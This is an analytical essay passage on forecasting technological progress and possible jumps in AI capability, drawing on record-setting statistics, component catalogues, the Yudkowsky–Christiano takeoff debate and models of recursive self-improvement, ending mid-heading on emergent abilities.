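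Suppose an old messaging system has a basic value of 10 to each user, plus 5 if everyone else is on it. A new system starts at a basic value of 8 and gains one point a year. It becomes technically better in year three, but nobody moves, because a user who switched alone would lose the 5 points. Switching alone becomes worthwhile only after year seven, when the new system's basic value passes 15. Each person who switches then makes the move more attractive to the rest, and all the users may switch within months. A forecaster who extended the trend in the number of users would predict that nobody will ever switch. Someone who knew how much users value being on the same system could predict roughly when the change will happen.

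### Three patterns in 6.8 million attempts

These theories rest mainly on case studies and a few industries. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, May 2026) is a much larger test, analysing about 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks. Every task has a numerical measure of success, such as the temperature at which a material superconducts or the speed of a racing car around a circuit. Each attempt therefore either sets a new record or falls short of the existing one.

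| Field | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical computing challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science competitions | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science matches | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on hard optimisation problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 |
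| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Kaggle competitions supply 85% of the attempts, so the evidence is less varied than the headline total suggests. However, Yin and Wang checked each dataset separately and found the same three patterns in all nine. The AI data are sparse by comparison, averaging only 27 attempts per task.

Yin and Wang found that waits between records, measured in attempts rather than days, are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are short but a few are so long that they contain most of the attempts. A wait ten times as long is between a hundred and a thousand times as rare. By contrast, if every attempt had a fixed one-in-ten chance of setting a record, a wait of 100 attempts would be about 13,000 times as rare as a wait of 10, and a wait of 1,000 would practically never happen. Yin and Wang acknowledge that heavy tails are hard to confirm in real data, so they also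 checked whether the current wait stays at a roughly constant share of all attempts so far, as a heavy tail would imply, and found that it does.

Records also accumulate more slowly than attempts, but faster than they would by pure luck. If each attempt were an independent random draw, a task would have about 7 records after 1,000 attempts and only 14 after a million. If each attempt had a constant chance of setting a record, records would grow in proportion to attempts. In the model that Yin and Wang fit to the real counts, a thousandfold increase in attempts brings roughly 500 times as many records.

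Finally, records cluster. A task with several recent records is likely to have another soon, while a task that has gone a long time without one is likely to go longer still. This makes near-term progress somewhat predictable, but long-term progress is less so because early luck has lasting effects. If records were independent, quadrupling the average number of records would at most about double the spread between tasks. In the data, the spread grows roughly in proportion to the average, so it would quadruple too. Some tasks progress far faster than others in the same field, and the difference doesn't average out over a longer history.

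### A model of resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain all three patterns with a model in which a solution has many components, each scored between 0 and 1, and its total performance is a weighted sum of those scores. On each attempt, an innovator either makes a radical reset or tries an incremental refinement.

In a reset, the innovator discards the existing solution and draws a new random score for every component. In a refinement, she keeps the best existing solution and redraws the score of one component. If the new score is higher, the solution sets a record and she moves on to the next component. Otherwise she tries the same component again.

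This procedure produces the clustering. If her current component scores 0.3, a random replacement beats it 70% of the time, so a record probably comes within a try or two, and she then moves to a component that may also be easy to improve. But if the component scores 0.99, only one try in a hundred succeeds, and progress stops for a while. A long lull is therefore evidence that the current component is hard to improve, and so a reason to expect the lull to continue.

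The waiting-time formula makes this precise. Let n be the number of attempts so far, Q the number since the last record, and w a number of further attempts. Then, approximately:

Chance of no record in the next w attempts = n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

Each fraction comes from a fact about random draws. If someone makes Q draws and then w more, the best of them all is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it was among the first Q is Q/(Q + w). The fraction with Q covers refinements, which start afresh after each record, and the fraction with n covers resets, which have to beat everything since the beginning. The proportion of resets to refinements cancels out of both, so a forecaster doesn't need to know it.

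After 1,000 attempts, the formula gives these chances of seeing no record:

| Attempts since the last record | In the next 10 attempts | In the next 100 | In the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 45% | 4.5% |

As a rule of thumb, a lull in this model has about an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. A breakthrough is never "overdue", and somebody who has seen 100 failures in a row should expect a longer wait than somebody who has seen 10.

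Yin and Wang also tested two predictions of the model. Refinement requires access to the best existing solution, so records should come faster when competitors can see it. In a series of programming contests, the organisers at first published all entries immediately and later kept them hidden for two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones over the same interval. The model also implies that the record holder's advantage should grow in a closed contest. In the data science competitions, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for other participants fell almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Yin and Wang similarly expect that AI developers who keep their best models private can go on refining them, while their rivals depend more on rare leaps. Forecasters can observe whether developers share their best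 models or keep them private.

### Frequent records without large jumps

Yin and Wang's data count records of any size, although they write of "rare, clustered jumps". A racing car that is a thousandth of a second faster counts as much as one that is ten seconds faster. In their model, refinements produce nearly all the records. If half of all attempts are resets, the formula gives about 72 records from refinements in the first 1,000 attempts and three or four from resets. A cluster is therefore mostly a run of refinements, and its combined gain may be small. The patterns support the idea that progress comes in bursts, but they don't show how often a burst carries a technology well above its trend.

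Counting attempts instead of days also changes the meaning of a lull. A lull of 1,000 attempts lasts more than three months if a contest receives ten entries a day, but only one day if it receives 1,000. In a field that keeps attracting more researchers, lulls measured in attempts could grow longer while records still arrive at a steady pace in calendar time. Forecasting the date of a record would require a separate forecast of the number of attempts, which Yin and Wang don't provide.

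### Electronic components, year by year

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026), a study of electronic components, supplies both missing quantities. M'Hamdi and Jeong used 1.74 million product records, with release years, from two distributors' catalogues to track individual specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the level that only the best 1% of new products reached, and they defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a year as an advance if the frontier improved by more than about 26%.

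The 29 specifications examined in detail had 63 episodes of advance, where an episode is an unbroken run of advance years. Of these episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. Across 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year brought an average of 79.3% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share of single-year episodes doesn't depend much on the 26% threshold, and stays between 72% and 83% with thresholds from about 12% to 100%.

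Both figures suggest strong bursts, but some of the effect comes from how the researchers chose their windows. If a hypothetical specification improved by either 12% or 41% each year, depending on a coin toss, each year would bring on average a third of any three-year gain. But if an analyst looked only at windows that began with a 41% year, the first year's share would rise to about 45%, because she would be selecting for a good first year and leaving the other two to chance. The real figure of 79% is well above that, so the components' progress is clearly more uneven than in this example.

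These results don't show that one advance affects the timing of the next. If each specification had a 22% chance of an advance every year regardless of its past, all advances were the same size, and nothing improved in between, 78% of episodes would last a single year and the first year would bring 79% of the three-year gain, almost exactly as in the real data. (The 22% is chosen to match the first figure, but the second then follows from it.) Rare advances at random times would therefore be enough to explain both results. M'Hamdi and Jeong note that establishing a mechanism of punctuated change would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

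Yearly data can also make gradual progress look sudden. An improvement that took ten months and one that took a day look the same if each falls within one calendar year. Gaps in the data have a stronger effect. M'Hamdi and Jeong use a year only if the catalogues contain at least 40 suitable products, and they compare each usable year with the previous usable one. If a specification improves by 10% a year but three years in a row are unusable, the next observation is 46% above the last and is recorded as a single-year advance, even though growth was steady. Conversely, a specification that grew by 25% every year, with no missing years, would never be recorded as having an advance, although it would improve more than ninefold in a decade.

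Some specifications progressed fairly smoothly. Memory clock speeds rose more gradually than most, and the maximum output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly changed. A burst of progress at the frontier may also have little immediate effect on the equipment people use, because for the typical specification only 1.46% of products come within three quarters of the frontier level. Electricity and computing similarly took decades to spread.

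### Market signals that made the forecasts worse

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict advances, using a wider set of 204 specifications. Their simpler model uses four facts about the frontier's history, including its recent movement and the time since the last advance. A larger model adds twenty facts about the market, such as the number of products on sale, the manufacturers' shares of the listings and progress in related specifications. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened.

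The extra information made the forecasts worse. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen non-advance. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The larger model scored 0.042 lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident. When it gave chances of 20% to 30%, averaging 24%, advances followed only 11% of the time. A more flexible statistical method gave a similar result.

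The simpler model also predicted poorly. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 10.9%. The simpler model had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.0980, and the larger one had 0.1048. A constant forecast of 10.9% would have scored 0.0975. That rate could only be known in hindsight, but the frontier's history still added strikingly little to it.

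This doesn't prove that advances in components are unpredictable. Product listings contain no sales figures or transaction prices, and M'Hamdi and Jeong suspect that such data would be more informative about which improvements are worth making. The data also included few advances, and in the early years the models had as few as 55 cases to fit. With so little data, twenty extra variables make it easy to mistake coincidences for signals. A forecaster who collects many plausible warning signs of a breakthrough without a long record to test them on runs the same risk.

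The components also give only weak support to Yin and Wang's finding that long lulls tend to continue. Each further year without an advance lowered the odds of one by about 9%, but when the researchers shuffled the advances at random within eight-year blocks, declines of that size were common. The effect could therefore come from slow changes in the industry's overall pace rather than from the individual lulls themselves.

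### Forecasting with steps instead of curves

Step-like progress also occurs in technologies other than electronic parts. In 2005 the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary of the results, the technologies' performance looked like a series of steps with little improvement in between, rather than the single S-shaped curve that many textbooks describe. In lighting, for example, gas-discharge lamps made no progress for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Sood and Tellis report that, after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead.

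A record that rises in steps is, by itself, weak evidence of sudden progress. The best product on the market stays the best until somebody sells a better one, so any record of this kind will rise in steps even if the research behind it advances a little every day. A stronger test is whether a forecaster who assumes steps predicts better than one who assumes a smooth curve.

In 2012, Sood and colleagues ran such a test on 25 technologies from six markets, including car batteries, computer displays and printers. Their Step And Wait model estimates the wait until each technology's next improvement and the size of that improvement. Both estimates combine the technology's own history with that of the others. Suppose technologies in general have a four-year wait between improvements, and the model gives this figure as much weight as two observed waits. For a technology with past waits of 9, 10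 and 11 years, the model would forecast a wait of 7.6 years, the average of 4, 4, 9, 10 and 11. For a technology with no history, it would forecast four years. The full model also adjusts for factors such as the number of competing technologies.

The researchers set aside the last five years of each technology's record and tested how well each model predicted them. Step And Wait did better than the traditional smooth curves, including the exponential growth of Moore's law, the rule that the density of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. Neither Moore's law nor a similar rule for hard drives held for all technologies even within a single market. This matters because small errors in a growth rate compound quickly. Over ten years, a technology that doubles every 18 months improves about a hundredfold, and one that doubles every year improves a thousandfold.

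Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with long average waits tend to take large steps. A long lull may therefore end in a bigger gain, which would bring the technology back towards its long-run trend rather than far above it. Yin and Wang's records can't show this. Sood and colleagues found that in markets with more competing technologies, improvements were smaller and came after longer waits. This seems to conflict with Anderson and Tushman's finding that progress is fastest when many designs compete. The two results may be compatible, since competing designs of one new technology differ from separate technologies that divide the available money and researchers. Still, a forecaster should hesitate to treat a crowded market as a sign that a burst is coming.

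Beating smooth curves is also a modest achievement. The model's central forecast gives one expected date and size for each step, but real steps will often come much earlier or later. Over the next few years, the most likely outcome for a single metric may well be no change, with a small chance of a large gain, and averaging the two would give a figure that matches neither.

### Adding many bursts together

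A whole field is easier to forecast than a single metric, because bursts of progress in different places partly cancel out. Suppose that each of 100 metrics has a 10% chance of doubling in any year and otherwise stays the same, which is close to the frequency of advances among the components. In 97% of years, between 4 and 16 of the metrics will double. An index that averages them on a logarithmic scale would therefore grow by 3% to 12% in nearly every year, and typically by about 7%. Someone who saw only the index could reasonably conclude that progress is gradual, even though each metric grows only by doubling in occasional years.

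This smoothing depends on the metrics moving independently. With 100 independent metrics, the yearly growth of the average varies a tenth as much as that of a single metric. If the metrics have a modest correlation of 0.2, it varies 46% as much, and adding thousands more metrics barely reduces that figure. Such correlations arise when metrics share a cause, such as a new manufacturing process or a general method that improves many products at once. A jump in a broad index is therefore much stronger evidence of a common breakthrough than a jump in a single metric.

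For AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index is an average of this general kind. It has risen steadily, but scores on individual tests can jump without moving it off trend. A forecaster predicting general capability can use a fairly narrow range around the trend, as long as she leaves some probability for a cause that moves many benchmarks together. To predict when a particular ability will appear, she needs a much wider range of dates.

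Averages are also a poor guide to tasks that require several abilities at once. If a task needs five of the 100 metrics to reach a certain level and four already have, the task becomes possible in the year the fifth doubles. That doubling would raise the index by only 0.7%.

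## The arguments over whether AI will jump

A jump in a broad measure of AI, such as the capabilities index, would need a cause that improves many abilities at once. Some researchers think AI is likely to have such a cause, and that the low base rate of jumps in other technologies therefore understates the chance of one in AI. AI Impacts listed eleven arguments for this view on a page published in February 2018 and last updated in May 2020. It found none compelling enough to raise its estimate for AI above the base rate, though it called the question open. The list predates most of the systems forecasters now study, but its arguments are still the main ones in the debate.

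### A missing insight

The most direct argument for a jump is that AI still lacks one important idea. *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a scenario in which a single insight turns systems that match patterns by brute force into ones that truly think, and AI goes directly from far below human level to human level or beyond. AI Impacts gives some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple enough for this. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and the mental operations needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require. If so, researchers could find what is missing in a few very large advances.

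Yudkowsky cites DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which he argued added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops the idea furthest in his 2025 "Foom and Doom" posts. He doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI and expects a different method, closer to how the brain learns, to replace them. Because he thinks the core of that method is fairly simple, he expects that getting from the first impressive version to one far beyond human ability will take very little work.

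AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but jumps are still rare. Someone who expects a jump from a simple idea would have to show both that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Christiano replies that new methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in important fields people notice and invest in them well before they take the lead.

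An invented example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose an old method scores 40, 50, 60 and 70 in four successive years, while a new one scores 5, 15, 45 and 135. The best score in each year is 40, 50, 60 and 135. The last score is far above the earlier trend, but anyone tracking the new method separately would have seen its score triple every year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a new method is visible before it takes the lead. Christiano expects years of warning, and Byrnes expects much less. The history of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is one test of this.

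### Humans and other apes

Human evolution is the best-known example of a possible jump in intelligence. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes the argument that AI may at some point speed up as humans did when they became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, far faster than earlier progress. Yudkowsky emphasizes how many abilities arrived together. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the same brains could also design nuclear plants, while other apes have not managed even a small part of a space programme. He concludes that a small change in design can produce many new skills.

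Christiano considers human evolution the best argument for a jump but still thinks it is weak. He argues that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was a side effect. An ability can improve suddenly when nobody is trying to improve it. But AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they would probably build something like a useful chimpanzee long before they built something like a human. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, which make groups smarter, rather than to better individual brains.

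Yudkowsky answered that a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that engineering is smooth. In his view, Christiano explained away the clearest relevant case and then assumed gradual progress. The criticism is fair, although a single case can't support a strong conclusion in either direction. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply critically, but its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast change.

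A related argument is that evolution, a slow process, produced human learning, a much faster one, so AI training will also produce something that learns far faster than the training itself. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. At least one important difference between the two cases is that genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learns, so before language most of that knowledge died with the animal, whereas developers can copy everything a trained model has learned. If human progress sped up mainly because language removed this obstacle, AI has no equivalent obstacle whose removal would cause a similar jump.

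Human evolution shows that minds with very broad abilities are possible and that a fairly small change can produce them. It is much weaker evidence about whether thousands of well-funded researchers would overlook such a change until late in the process. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans, rather than groups, were radically better than apes at specific mental tasks, and if evolution had plausibly been selecting for those tasks.

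### Computing power waiting for a better method

A new method could have a larger effect if the computers needed to exploit it already exist. According to AI Impacts, searching for a good AI design probably takes much more computing power than training a system with that design, and training takes much more than running the trained system. Whoever finds a good design may therefore have enough hardware to train it many times and run a huge number of copies. Yudkowsky imagined a developer who gets one humanlike system to work, builds a version 100 times as large by adding processors, and runs some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person's.

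AI Impacts points out that nearly all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore magnify a jump but can't easily create one. Also, if adding hardware alone brought unusually large gains, developers would have little reason to leave hardware unused.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A developer that suddenly became confident in a new method could stop its experiments and make the next training run up to ten times larger. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a tenfold increase equals about a year and a half of normal growth. The jump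 would be noticeable but limited, unless the method itself brought a much larger gain.

Whether it could do so depends on how methods and computing power combine. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider this formula, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms (the methods used to build the system) and T is the computing power used in training:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. A leap in A from 10 to 100 raises capability to 10,000, because there is already enough computing power to support better algorithms. But a further leap to 1,000 changes nothing until T also grows. The researchers cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped most at large scale, with gains of about 2.5 times a year for the biggest training runs and 1.5 times for small ones. A new method might therefore need more computing power before it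 helps much, which is the reverse of what the argument assumes. Another explanation they offer is that AI researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If so, AI researchers might find different methods once that growth stopped. An early test of any new method would be how much it improves capability on hardware that developers already own.

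### The last missing component

Some tasks need several abilities at once, so an AI system could suddenly become useful when it gains the last one. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights wouldn't necessarily have 95% of the final system's ability. AI Impacts gives a similar example, that half a word processor isn't a useful forerunner of a whole one.

Replacing people could have the same effect. A self-driving car has to handle every part of driving well enough before it can replace a human driver. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars become common. More generally, an AI system might be worth much more once it goes from slightly worse than a human worker to slightly better.

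AI Impacts replies that people can often supply whatever the machine lacks. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't cause a leap in navigation. Not every ability can be shared this way, since a computer's fast reactions do little for someone steering by hand. But human workers also differ widely in skill, and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks, which spreads the change out over time.

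Investment can also smooth out progress when a technology becomes much more valuable past some threshold. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would pay almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. The first such gun might then be a technical leap, but it would cost so much that buyers got only slightly more for their money. The group offers this as theory rather than an established pattern, though nuclear weapons may be an example, since their explosive power per dollar did not clearly leap.

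Current AI is useful even though it lacks major abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally grew 100-fold in six months. Yet OpenAI's agents are far more reliable at some kinds of research work than at others. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which incomplete systems have almost no value. The value of AI could still jump when it can work without any human correction. If a project has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 36% of projects, and one that reaches 99% will complete 82%. Forecasters could look for this threshold by checking whether the value of AI rises smoothly as people correct fewer of its mistakes.

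### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano argues against a jump in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". He starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and nearly as useful. If a developer could spend a certain sum on an AI system that would transform the world, someone else could probably have made large profits six months earlier by spending half as much on a weaker one. Those profits would attract more money and more researchers, who would find the remaining easy improvements. By the time anyone built the strongest system, the world would already have changed a great deal.

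Christiano acknowledges nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception, but he thinks physics gave good reasons to expect that jump and sees no equally good reasons to expect one in AI. Yudkowsky disputes the general rule and offers Bitcoin as a counterexample. He knows of no cryptocurrency from a year earlier that contained nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also accuses Christiano of treating mature, competitive industries as the normal case without defending that choice. Christiano accepts that a small group sometimes surprises a large field, but he considers such cases a small share of all progress.

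This argument depends on what counts as the field. Before the Wright brothers, few people were building aeroplanes, but many were working on balloons and airships. A small team that made a breakthrough in AI could similarly be seen as an exception in a crowded field or as the only serious entrant in a new one. To test Christiano's rule, forecasters would have to define the field before the breakthrough. They will generally find more jumps if they define fields narrowly. Historically, large jumps were concentrated in secondary features of technologies, which gives Christiano some support.

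Hanson makes a similar argument about the lumpiness of innovation, or how much of the gain comes from a few large advances. He thinks most gains come from many small advances and doubts that AI is an exception. As rough evidence, he notes that citations in AI research are about as concentrated in a few papers as in other fields. But citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may differ from how much it improves a system. And an ordinary amount of lumpiness still allows an occasional large advance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because he expected the first advanced AIs to be copies of human brains and machine learning has progressed much faster than that technology. This counts against his forecast, but his evidence on lumpiness doesn't depend on it.

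The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that after a new method appears, companies first have to build products with it, and then people and institutions have to change how they work, which can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a strong reason to doubt a sudden leap in economic output, but a much weaker reason to doubt a leap in what the best system can do under test conditions. Yudkowsky agrees that regulation and slow adoption hold technologies back, but he concludes that AI could become extremely powerful before it has much effect on the economy.

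### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed

In September 2021, Yudkowsky replied to "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage in an online chat and then discussed it with Christiano. They disagreed mainly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses the same definition. Even in a slow takeoff, output would grow by about 19% a year during those four years, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades.

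Both also expected developers to build general AI deliberately, after seeing how valuable it would be, and thought it could eventually improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be earlier, weaker systems and that some might make money, but he denied that they would necessarily come years earlier or have effects of a similar size. He noted that the first nuclear reactor also had a version that could not quite sustain a chain reaction, about an hour before the one that could.

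According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the probability of a sudden takeoff at about one third. He is a gradualist only by comparison with Yudkowsky, and among most other people he would count as someone who takes jumps very seriously.

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts for the years before takeoff were harder to tell apart. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at an ordinary pace until an abrupt end. Christiano expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, but to have little effect on total output until fairly late. Several years of ordinary economic growth fit both views. Trillions of dollars in AI revenue well before any system could replace most workers would be clearer evidence for Christiano's view.

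Their terms have also caused confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could begin and end sooner than a sudden one, because useful early systems would help speed up later progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that even gradual AI progress could look abrupt in economic data if AI were a tiny part of the economy until just before transforming it. Forecasters can therefore infer little about dates from the word "slow", and a sudden rise in output wouldn't prove that the technology had jumped.

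### Acceleration without a jump

Recursive self-improvement can speed up progress without a jump, and a simple equation describes the effect. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of the same ability. Let C be the capability of the best system. If human researchers and computing power stay fixed, then

rate of improvement in A = k × A^s × C^p

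Here k is a constant. The exponent s measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and it is low if each discovery makes the next much harder. The exponent p measures how strongly research speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Capability itself depends on efficiency, so let C = A^q. Substituting this gives

rate of improvement in A = k × A^r, where r = s + p × q

The returns parameter r is the percentage by which research speeds up when efficiency rises by 1%. For example, if s is 0.5, p is 0.7 and q is 1, then r is 1.2. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is k × A^(r − 1). Each time A doubles, the next doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take:

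| Returns parameter r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | growth slows down |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | growth stays steady |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | growth accelerates |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the one before, so there is no single month in which AI leaps. But the effect compounds, and the seventh year would bring about six doublings, compared with one in the first. By the end of the seventh year, efficiency would be nearly a year ahead of where the sixth year's growth rate would have put it. All the doublings together would take less than eight years, after which the equation gives an infinite value. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. Real progress would have to slow before then, because computing power, data or something else would run short.

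The equation also helps assess a disagreement from 2021. Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small change can matter enormously in a feedback loop. The reaction in a nuclear pile will die down if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 more, but will keep growing if the average is 1.001. But a pile changes fast mainly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If r rose from 0.99 to 1.01, a doubling time of 12 months would start shrinking by less than 1% with each doubling. Crossing the threshold would be barely noticeable at first unless r kept rising or each round of AI research became very short.

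Economic growth is a partial historical precedent, because it accelerated for many centuries and then stopped accelerating. *Hyperbolic growth* lists rough estimates of how long world output took to double over the past two thousand years. The first doubling took 1,000 years, the next took 600, and the one completed by 1975 took only 15. The following doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken even longer.

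Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI is getting better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a sequence of systems in which each helps to build a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. Progress can speed up without this. If each advance takes 20% more work than the last, but the amount of work done per month rises by 50% between them, an advance that takes 12 months will be followed by one that takes 9.6. The second arrives faster because more people and machines are working on it, even though it is harder to achieve.

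### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI already contributes enough to research to keep accelerating progress without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which requires r to be above 1. AI Impacts had written that a quantitative model of this kind would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion if it implied very fast growth.

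Their calculation starts from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For AI to sustain that pace on its own, it would have to triple research effort every time efficiency tripled. On past data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

The current figure appears to be lower. Anthropic staff reported that the company's AI made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since a time when studies found no clear benefit, so productivity rose about 9% per point. At this rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort, and the loop would fade without more people and hardware.

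This result depends on uncertain estimates. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Another survey of technical workers that they cite found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply roughly 2% to 4% per index point over the same rise. But one estimate in their review puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit per index point has been increasing, so an average over the period could understate the latest value. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the data can't rule out that it soon will be.

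Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power the second process needs, the total falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. The total can never fall below 50, so efficiency at most doubles, however much AI improves the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely. A shortage of good data or of computing power for experiments could also hold back AI research.

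The gains may also be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run more efficiently. They could accelerate this kind of research without becoming much better at the messier work that most of the economy depends on. The researchers think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, but they note that a narrow system might discover a method with wider uses.

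A faster trend alone won't settle the question either. A stronger feedback loop would help explain the recent speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's models, but so would higher spending. A controlled experiment inside an AI developer would be better evidence, if it compared how much research teams achieve with newer and older models on the same computing budget.

### Which arguments support a jump

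These arguments would change a forecast in different ways. The possibility of a missing insight is the clearest reason to raise the probability of a jump in general capability. Adding the last missing component can also produce such a jump, but it more often implies a sudden change in practical use. The example of human evolution makes both somewhat more plausible. Unused computing power would mainly make a jump larger if something else caused it.

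| Argument | Effect on the chance of a jump | Effect on other parts of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Missing insight | raises it directly | lasting faster growth is possible afterwards |
| Human evolution | raises it slightly | supports wide abilities arriving together |
| Unused computing power | little effect alone | makes any jump larger |
| Last missing component | raises it for particular tasks | sudden changes in use |
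| Christiano and Hanson | lower it | favour gradual but possibly very fast growth |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | lower it mainly for economic output | slower adoption |
| Recursive self-improvement | little direct effect | raises the chance of acceleration |

Recursive self-improvement is mainly a reason to expect faster growth, but it can also raise the chance of a jump indirectly. If a missing insight has a 1% chance of being found in a year of today's research, and AI triples the amount of useful research done each year, the yearly chance rises to about 3%. This assumes that AI is as good at finding new ideas as at refining old ones, and its contribution to finding new ideas is the most uncertain. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research should therefore first assume a steeper trend, then make a smaller adjustment for jumps.

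## Sudden abilities and single inventions inside AI

Language models have gained some abilities abruptly as they grew, and a few inventions, above all the transformer, seem to account for much of AI's progress. People who expect sudden advances in AI often cite these two observations, and both are largely correct. But an ability can appear abruptly even when the skills behind it improve steadily, and the benefits of a hugely important invention can take many years to arrive.

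### The claim of emergent abilities

In June 2022, Wei and colleagues published "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They tested models mainly with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt without further training. On an emergent task, models below a certain size do no better than chance, and larger ones do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. The 2022 paper gathered more than 5,500 citations in four years, according to *Emergence* (2025).

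Emergence is a problem for anyone who forecasts by extending trends. If four models of increasing size all score 25% on a test with four possible answers, the trend is flat, and extending it would not predict that a fifth model will score 70%. However, the graphs in this debate plot ability against the size of the model or the computing power used to train it, not against the date. Computing power normally takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold, so an ability that is missing in one model and present in another trained with ten times the computing power could have grown gradually in between.

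In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule could make progress look sudden. Many tests use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Progress is often smooth when researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to each correct token (a word or part of a word). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the sudden jumps to a threshold effect, in which a hidden score rises smoothly past a fixed pass mark.

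### Fifty correct steps

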